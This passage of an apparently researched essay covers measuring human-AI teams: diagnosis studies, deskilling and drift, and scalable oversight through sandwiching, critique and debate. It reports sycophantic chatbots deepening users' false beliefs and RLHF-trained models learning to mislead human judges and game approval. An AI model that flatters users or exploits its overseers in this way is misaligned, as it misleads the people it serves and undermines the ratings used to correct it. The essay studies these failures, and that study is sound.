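Breda and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% in the medical scenarios as a fall in the AI's accuracy caused by laypeople supplying the information. The 34.5% figure measures how often users named a relevant condition, and the models mentioned one in about 69% of those conversations. Better interviewing therefore addresses only the smaller part of the loss, the drop from 94.9% to about 69%, although their reading implies that it might recover all of it.

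### What questions do to the user's attention

A model that asks questions could also make people check its answer less carefully. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still displayed beside the chat. For example, a recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within one.

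| | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Part of the rise in acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations they received matched the preferences they had just given, so they had less reason to ask for changes. They also reported the planted errors less often (30% of the time, compared with 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

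In the group that answered questions, people pointed out an error 23% of the time when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it concerned something else. After discussing delivery, for example, they may have assumed that the assistant had got delivery right. The researchers wrote the questions and planted the errors in advance, and the participants weren't worried about their health, so the effect on patients could be larger or smaller.

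*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that 130 people preferred a health assistant that asked for context. Evaluators choosing between models can't tell from this preference alone whether the answers were better, people read them less carefully, or both.

### Will better models close the gap?

On an optimistic view, most of the failures in the 2024 transcripts look fixable. A newer model can interview the patient, give the same advice to people who describe the same symptoms, and put the most likely diagnosis first instead of giving a mostly wrong list. If a model gave one clear, correct suggestion in 90% of conversations and people accepted it 90% of the time, the pair would be right in 81% of cases. Better medical judgement would also help, particularly with the choice of care, where the 2024 models had plenty of room to improve.

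People don't always lose the right answer when they work with a model, and some already get most of the benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the reply, so the result may not carry over to the general public.

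The pessimistic case is that the 2024 models already identified the conditions 94.9% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped people name them. Users may also get only part of the benefit of a stronger model, as happened with GPT-4o in *ChatBench*. And if people read less carefully after answering a model's questions, some of the gain at the first stage will be lost at the third.

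Both sides could be right about different parts of the conversation. Existing evidence gives good reason to expect that newer models will collect more information and mention the right condition more often. There is much less evidence that members of the public will pick out that condition and act on it. A completed trial, described in Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, could help show whether they do. Laypeople in China answered a medical question unaided, then consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again.

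A more direct test would repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues with a current model, since they have published their scenarios and data. With 600 responses, an evaluator could estimate the success rate at each stage to within about four percentage points. If the model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations but users named one only half as often, the developer would know to work on how the model presents its answer.

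## Following the pair over repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted one session. A doctor who consults a model every day for a year may change in ways that a single session can't show. The doctor may become surer of beliefs that the model's answers keep supporting, get out of practice at working alone, or adopt the model's way of interpreting cases. Each change needs its own measure, because a doctor's score without the model can stay the same while their confidence or pattern of mistakes shifts.

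### When the model keeps agreeing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. A person states a belief, the model supplies something that fits it, and the person takes this as new evidence and returns more convinced. But the model supplied that evidence because it fit the belief, so it is a poor reason to think the belief is true.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a variant of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three had to be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess at the rule and how sure they were. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence.

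| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, but became more confident. When the researchers told the chatbot to fit people's guesses, they also told it to obey the true rule, so checking its sequences for errors would not have revealed the problem.

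Good reasoning doesn't protect people from this. Suppose the puzzle uses only numbers from 2 to 20, and the true rule is any three even numbers. That rule allows 1,000 sequences, and only eight of them rise in steps of two. If someone guesses "even numbers rising by two" and then sees 8-10-12, a random draw is 125 times as likely to produce that sequence under the guess as under the true rule. A perfect reasoner who assumed a random draw would therefore multiply the odds on the guess by 125. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the guess, the odds shouldn't change.

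Batista and Griffiths prove a general version:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Here *d*₀ is what people knew at the start, *d*₁ is the example chosen to fit their guess, and *h* is any possible rule. Averaged over many such people, belief in each rule is the same after the example as before it, so the group learns nothing even though its members become more certain.

The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment compares ways of choosing examples and doesn't show how people would have done without one.

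In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations. An ideal reasoner starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth, and reports one. In some rounds it gives whatever answer best supports the reasoner's opinion, and in the rest it picks a fact at random. The researchers counted how often the reasoner became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

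If the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, the reasoner became falsely certain in half of the conversations. This happened less often when the chatbot could report only true facts, or when the reasoner knew that it might flatter. Even with both protections, false certainty was significantly more common with a chatbot that flattered in at least 20% of rounds than with an impartial one. Reasoners who knew about the flattery did worse when the chatbot selected true facts than when it invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

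### Why neutral questions miss it

A neutral test gives a sycophantic model no opinion to agree with, so 60% of the facts the simulated chatbot reports would favour the truth. Suppose instead that a user has voiced the false view, and the chatbot always flatters but never lies. It reports a fact supporting that view unless both available facts favour the truth, so only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the facts this user receives favour the truth.

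For a user who has stated the true view, the figure rises to 84%. If users are evenly split between the two views, the average is still 60%. An evaluator could therefore read thousands of real conversations and find no bias, unless they separated users who began with a wrong belief from those who began with a right one.

A better test asks each question three ways: with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with a wrong one. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of seven model families in which simple statements of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. That measures the model's behaviour. For the pair, the evaluator also needs to record the person's answers and confidence over many sessions, on questions with known answers, and calculate

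overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right.

If a lawyer's average confidence rises from 60% in January to 85% in June while the lawyer is still right 60% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 25 points. User ratings are unlikely to reveal this, since Batista and Griffiths also cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use the models that gave them again.

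Reinforcement doesn't always happen. The simulated reasoner had no source except the chatbot, while a real lawyer also has colleagues, judges and opponents. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen some people's political views and weaken others'. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

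### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Weeks of influence can also have less effect than one conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

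Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Some of that larger shift would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, 8 or 9 of the 21 points would remain after a month, still far more than the 1 point from covert argument.

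The result is a good reason not to assume that small daily influences add up to a large one. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the chatbot argued against people's beliefs instead of agreeing with them. The policy also came up only when the conversation turned to it, whereas a radiologist may ask a model the same kind of question 50 times a day.

### Colonoscopies without the software

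Woods asked in 1985 how people would keep the skill to judge a machine's answers once the machine did the work. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place. The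 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Sánchez points out that the season, a general trend or a change in patients could explain the fall. The later patients were younger (a median of 59, compared with 62) and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences would have opposite effects on the detection rate. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reasons for referral had also changed, and the researchers didn't know the reason for more than a third of patients.

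Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it "points to a genuine change in behavior". The doctors' behaviour may have changed rather than their skill. With an average of almost 28 years' experience, they are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they might search less carefully after getting used to software that helps them search. If so, a reminder might help more than retraining.

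A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
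| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that went without AI throughout.

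The effect could be different for people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better, but the study covered only six doctors.

A fall in unaided performance would also distort the three-arm comparison. Suppose doctors using the software find adenomas in 30% of patients. If an evaluator first measures their unaided rate three months after the software is introduced, the evaluator would compare 30% with 22.4% and report an augmentation of 7.6 points. Compared with the original unaided rate of 28.4%, the gain is only 1.6 points.

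### Calculating the rate of drift

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off. Their human cognitive drift rate is

HCDR = [*Q*(*t*₂) − *Q*(*t*₁)] / (*t*₂ − *t*₁),

where *Q* is the person's unaided score and *t* is the time of the test. They recommend making the pair perform as well as possible on condition that this rate doesn't fall below zero.

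In the Polish study, the midpoints of the two periods were about three months apart, so the rate was −6.0 / 3, or −2 points a month. Taken literally, that would leave the doctors finding no adenomas at all within another year. Two measurements can't show whether performance is falling steadily or fell once and then settled, so an evaluator needs several tests and should fit a line through them:

slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*Q* − *Q̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

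where *t̄* and *Q̄* are the averages of the times and scores. Here are invented unaided scores for doctors who have a model and for a comparison group who don't.

| Month | With access to the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 79 | 80 |
| 6 | 77 | 79 |
| 9 | 76 | 80 |
| 12 | 73 | 78 |
| Slope per month | −0.57 | −0.13 |

The comparison group also got slightly worse, perhaps because the later cases were harder. After subtracting that group's slope, the drift associated with the model is −0.43 points a month, or about five points a year.

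One person's scores are too noisy to track change over repeated use. The score of a doctor who is right 80% of the time will vary by chance by about four points on a test of 100 cases, and the 95% margin of error for the change between two such tests is about 11 points. Averaging over 50 doctors reduces that margin to about 1.6 points, though it will be somewhat larger if some doctors drift faster than others. Detecting changes in rates from routine work takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

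Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a simulation, and one of them, the dependency ratio, is misleading. It divides the model's score by the pair's. If a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time and the doctor never looks at the model's answers, the ratio is 1, at the top of the range Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated". A better measure of dependence would be how often the doctor changes an answer after seeing the model's.

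A negative drift rate isn't always a reason to stop using a model. Gutoreva and colleagues note that people have long used tools to remember and calculate, and that this has often reorganised mental work without weakening it. A hospital might reasonably accept that its doctors have become slower at arithmetic. It has more reason to worry if they get worse at tasks they still have to do without the software, or at recognising when the model is wrong.

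### Coming to think like the model

A person can lose independence without losing skill. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on how an AI's language spreads into conversations between people.

In one study, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to be either warm or formal, so some participants often saw "sorry" and others often saw "regarding". Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The researchers counted how many of the AI's words each participant reused. To account for words anyone would use when discussing complaints, they compared this with the overlap between the same speech and the words shown to someone in the other group. On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with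 the AI text the participant had seen and 2.79 with the other group's, a small but statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.02). This is about one extra word in every five utterances, although Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one word in a typical 20-word utterance.

In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over video while a recorded AI voice gave hints. After a hint, teams were more likely to use the AI's name for an object and to talk about whatever it had just mentioned. Their use of its terms rose most, by about 15 percentage points, when the voice sounded human and the hints were helpful. Yet 77% of participants did not regard the AI as a team member, and most didn't trust it much. Asking people whether they trust a model may therefore not reveal how much it directs their attention.

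Both experiments took place within a single session, and Riedl and colleagues say they did not observe changes over days or weeks. They also did not test whether people began to make the AI's mistakes, which is a concern because people who learn to focus on the same things as the model may overlook the same things too. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people were right less often on questions the model got wrong if they had seen its answers, but nobody has shown that this effect persists months later when people work without the model.

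An evaluator can measure convergence by checking how often the person, working alone, is right on cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and the model is right in 80.

| Doctor's unaided answers | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the model is right (80 cases) | 56 | 60 |
| Right where the model is wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 10 |
| Right overall | 70 | 70 |

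The doctor's drift rate is zero, but the number of model mistakes the doctor could have corrected has fallen from 14 to 10, which also lowers the pair's ceiling. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest tracking how closely a person's decisions follow the model's, but that alone would not show whether the doctor had learned right answers from the model or picked up its mistakes.

The comparison has to use answers from the same version of the model in January and December. Otherwise, an update could change which cases the model gets wrong and make the doctor seem to have moved toward or away from it, even if the doctor hasn't changed.

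### A schedule for the first year

Suppose a hospital group plans to give a model to doctors at ten clinics. It could randomly choose five clinics to start now and have the other five start in a year, so that the later clinics provide a comparison group and every clinic eventually gets the model.

| When | What the doctors do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Twice in the month before the start | Judge past cases alone and rate their confidence | The baseline, and how much scores rise with practice |
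| Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Judge new cases alone, at all ten clinics | Drift, overconfidence and convergence |
| Months 3 and 12 | Judge further cases with the model, at the five early clinics | Whether the pair still catches the model's errors |
| After a four-week break from the model | Judge new cases alone | Whether any loss is temporary |

The evaluator should rotate the sets of cases between dates so that a hard set in month 12 isn't mistaken for lost skill. It is difficult to prevent model updates for a whole year, or to stop people in the comparison group from using a model privately, so the evaluator should at least record both.

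Some people may be unwilling to wait a year, and some developers in METR's research refused to work without AI at all. The doctors who have become most dependent may be the most likely to skip the unaided tests, which would make the average loss look smaller than it is. Suppose 70 doctors lose 2 points each and 30 lose 12 each, for an average loss of 5. If 20 of those 30 skip the final test, the average loss among the remaining 80 is 3.25.

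In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate seems to rise from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% afterwards. But three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so they counted for much less in the later figure. If each doctor had the same weight as in the first phase, the final rate would be about 30%, a slight fall. Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors and found no significant change. An evaluator should likewise compare each person with their own baseline.

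It also helps to work out how much the missing people could matter. In the number puzzle, 16.1% of those who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if everyone missing from the random group had gone from 0 to 100, its average would have changed by

0.839 × (−56.8) + 0.161 × 100 = −31.6,

so confidence would still have fallen sharply. Where a plausible guess about the missing people would reverse the result, the evaluator should report that the study can't settle the question, and try to persuade some of them to take one last test.

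## When the person's task is to check the model

In most of the experiments so far, people had a question to answer and the model helped them. Developers also pay people to judge a model's answers, and use those judgements in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The judge and the model are still a pair, and together they reach a conclusion about whether the answer is right. But the model may know more about the subject than the judge. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a model scalable oversight.

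### Sandwiching

To check whether a judge has supervised a model well, an evaluator needs someone who knows more than both. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are satisfied with the result, and the experts then grade it.

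In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice out of a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Their position resembles that of anyone supervising a model that outperforms every expert, except that here doctors can find the mistakes afterwards. If *E* is the experts' score and *H*, *M* and *P* are the scores of the person, the model and the pair, one way to express the result is

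share of the gap closed = [*P* − max(*H*, *M*)] / [*E* − max(*H*, *M*)].

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People chatted with an Anthropic model, far weaker than current ones, about 100 multiple-choice questions in two sets. One set came mostly from practice exams, and the other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which people couldn't read in full within the five-minute limit.

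| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Pair | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs achieved synergy on both tasks and closed about 40% of the gap on the exam questions and 37% on the reading. The trial was small, with five people per task. The researchers also left out the best person in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, too well to count as non-experts. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and they showed participants the right answer after every question, which is impossible when the answers aren't known.

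Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations about an exam question were less likely to get it right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

That strategy can produce synergy without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 24 of those 40 right and 33 of the other 60, for a score of 57. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, the pair scores 73, although the person checked none of the model's answers. If a newer model gets all 40 right and 45 of the other 60, it scores 85 alone, and the pair also scores 85. A sandwiching result of this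 kind would be weak evidence about whether people can supervise better models.

Researchers still use the design, including for tasks without multiple-choice answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users with limited software expertise try to get a model to produce what they have in mind, and an expert who took no part in the work assesses how closely the result matches it.

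### Critique and debate

A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. In critique, a model therefore lists possible faults in an answer for the judge to consider. The critique may be wrong too, so the judge might need a critique of the critique. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, builds on this. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

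Critique has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

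*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success for debate with human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate.

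Khan and colleagues also selected for more persuasive arguments, this time with a language model as the judge. This made the judge more accurate in debates, where persuasiveness helped the side arguing for the truth more than the other side, and less accurate with a single adviser. They doubt that debate would work as well without verified quotations, since a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

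The newest experiment removed both the hidden text and the quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Judges chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

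This result is weaker support for debate than it sounds. The final figure corresponds to 53 of 92 people, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the judges may have done no better than chance. They also started below 50%, so judges who forgot their first answer and guessed would have improved by almost nine points. The group with the single adviser started at 51%, so guessing would not have improved its score.

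Carro and colleagues found that when several people read the debate and voted, with more weight for the more confident, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other didn't help, as individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 after a debate were right 70.1% of the time. Accuracy across the debate experiments ranges from about 58% to 88%, and the highest result comes from the experiment that gave judges evidence they could trust. An evaluator who reports a result for debate should say what the judges could verify.

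### When research makes the judge surer of a mistake

A judge with time and an internet connection should be able to check an answer without a second model. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers in the UK, who each judged 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the judges

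1. gave a probability for each option,
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and gave new probabilities,
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave final probabilities.

The researchers told the judges that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

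Judges with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. They would have scored 75% by copying every answer, so about 16 hours of research per person did not make them more accurate than copying would have.

Reading the model's answer moved judges towards it, and their own research then moved them further in the same direction, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than right ones. The pattern persisted in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. A wrong answer about contract law may still define a contract correctly, and a judge who confirms the definition may come to trust the conclusion.

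Another possible explanation is that the web is misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so research would have made people surer of the wrong option even if they hadn't seen the model's answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges in the main study. But ten people are too few to tell whether this explanation is right. A stronger test would have a large group research the same questions without seeing the model's answer, then compare how often they and the main study's judges ended up confident in the option the model had chosen.

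In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about four such questions each. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but again stayed below the model's 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. This made no clear difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, they were right more often than the other half when the model was wrong.

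The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. If the model had made the same mistake consistently, people would have had fewer contradictions to notice.

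### What this means for human feedback

People who rate answers for training normally see the answer before they judge it, as the freelancers did. Recchia and colleagues point out that the effect could arise even when a rater doesn't see the answer first, because the rater may guess what a capable model would say. They recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer.

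Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a judge is for training. Here are four judges of a model that is right 75% of the time.

| Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Judge's accuracy | Difference in approval | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 0 points | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 20 points | 0.76 |
| 80% | 40% | 75% | 40 points | 1.09 |
| 70% | 10% | 75% | 60 points | 1.81 |

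All four judges are equally accurate. But the first approves everything, so training on that judge's ratings can't favour right answers over wrong ones. The last judge is seven times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

Having people check only the sentences where a model is least confident can improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were correct on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

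When the people also saw the model's search results and selected evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies they were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. When they saw the model's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people became more practised, and by then, help that pointed to an answer was making them perform worse. A result from the start of a rating project may therefore not hold a few months later.

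### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Training can also change how easy a model's mistakes are to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

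For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, the reward was for passing two simple tests that resembled the checks people made.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
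| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that were actually correct hardly changed. The judges hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). Training the models on true correctness instead made wrong answers mislead people far less often, so the problem was what the reward measured rather than this kind of training.

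The models were small and are now old, and the judges worked under time limits. The size of the effect may be quite different for current models and professional raters. But any developer who relies on approval faces the same problem of measurement. If judges approve a share *T* of right answers and *F* of wrong ones, and a share *x* of answers are right, then

approval = *Tx* + *F*(1 − *x*).

Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is 60.5%. After training, the model is still right half the time, but judges now approve 65% of its wrong answers, so approval rises to 72.5%. A developer who assumed that the judges were as reliable as before would calculate

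*x* = (0.725 − 0.41) / (0.80 − 0.41) = 0.81,

and conclude that the model had improved from 50% to 81% correct. Collecting more ratings would make the approval figure more precise without revealing the mistake. The developer has to measure *T* and *F* again after each round of training, on a sample of answers that experts have graded.

Debate might make the ratings harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate makes models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly. They compared debate with standard training on AI feedback, so the result doesn't show how well human judges would do. In another study they cite, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

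### Models that persuade better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also increased charitable donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

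The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

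None of this shows how often a judge would approve a wrong answer. The conversations were about policies and donations, and the listeners' task was not to find errors. They heard only one side, whereas a judge in a debate hears both, and the two sides can be equally persuasive. Persuasion also helps a judge when the model is right.

The results do suggest that a judge finding a case strong is poor evidence that the case is true. An evaluator comparing two models should check whether the one with higher approval simply made more claims. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each debater's turn to 100. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a rating may enter the training data long before then.

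### What to record about a judge

A report should give the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, with the number of each. It should also describe the errors, because some are much harder to catch. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI advice to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy most when it was nearly right. The study also compared two forms of assistance. When the advice was correct, people were about equally accurate with both (86.7% and 82.0%, not a reliable difference). When it was wrong, people with the second form lost less accuracy, which a test with only correct advice would not have shown.

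Confidence is useful if judges are right more often when they are surer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 65% of judgements were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. A developer could use these judgements for training and send the rest to someone else. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 28% of judges were at least 85% sure, but they were right only 75% of the time. They were more reliable than the other judges but still overconfident by at least ten percentage points.

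The evaluator should also report average confidence separately for wrong judgements. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, access to the model raised judges' confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%. Judges went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, a seemingly harmless change, but these averages don't show whether they also became more confident in their wrong answers, as the freelancers did.

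The time judges spend checking answers can help explain a high error rate. If they approve 60% of wrong answers after three minutes but only 20% after half an hour, the developer can pay for more time. If the rate barely changes, the developer needs better evidence or different judges. The simplest way to test the effect of time is to assign judges at random to different time limits. Recording the time also shows whether a new model's answers take longer to check, which accuracy figures don't measure.

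### Questions that nobody can grade

All these measurements need ground truth, which is missing where oversight matters most. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so it is hard to verify that a method works on them. Bowman and colleagues likewise list their use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions as a limitation of their results.

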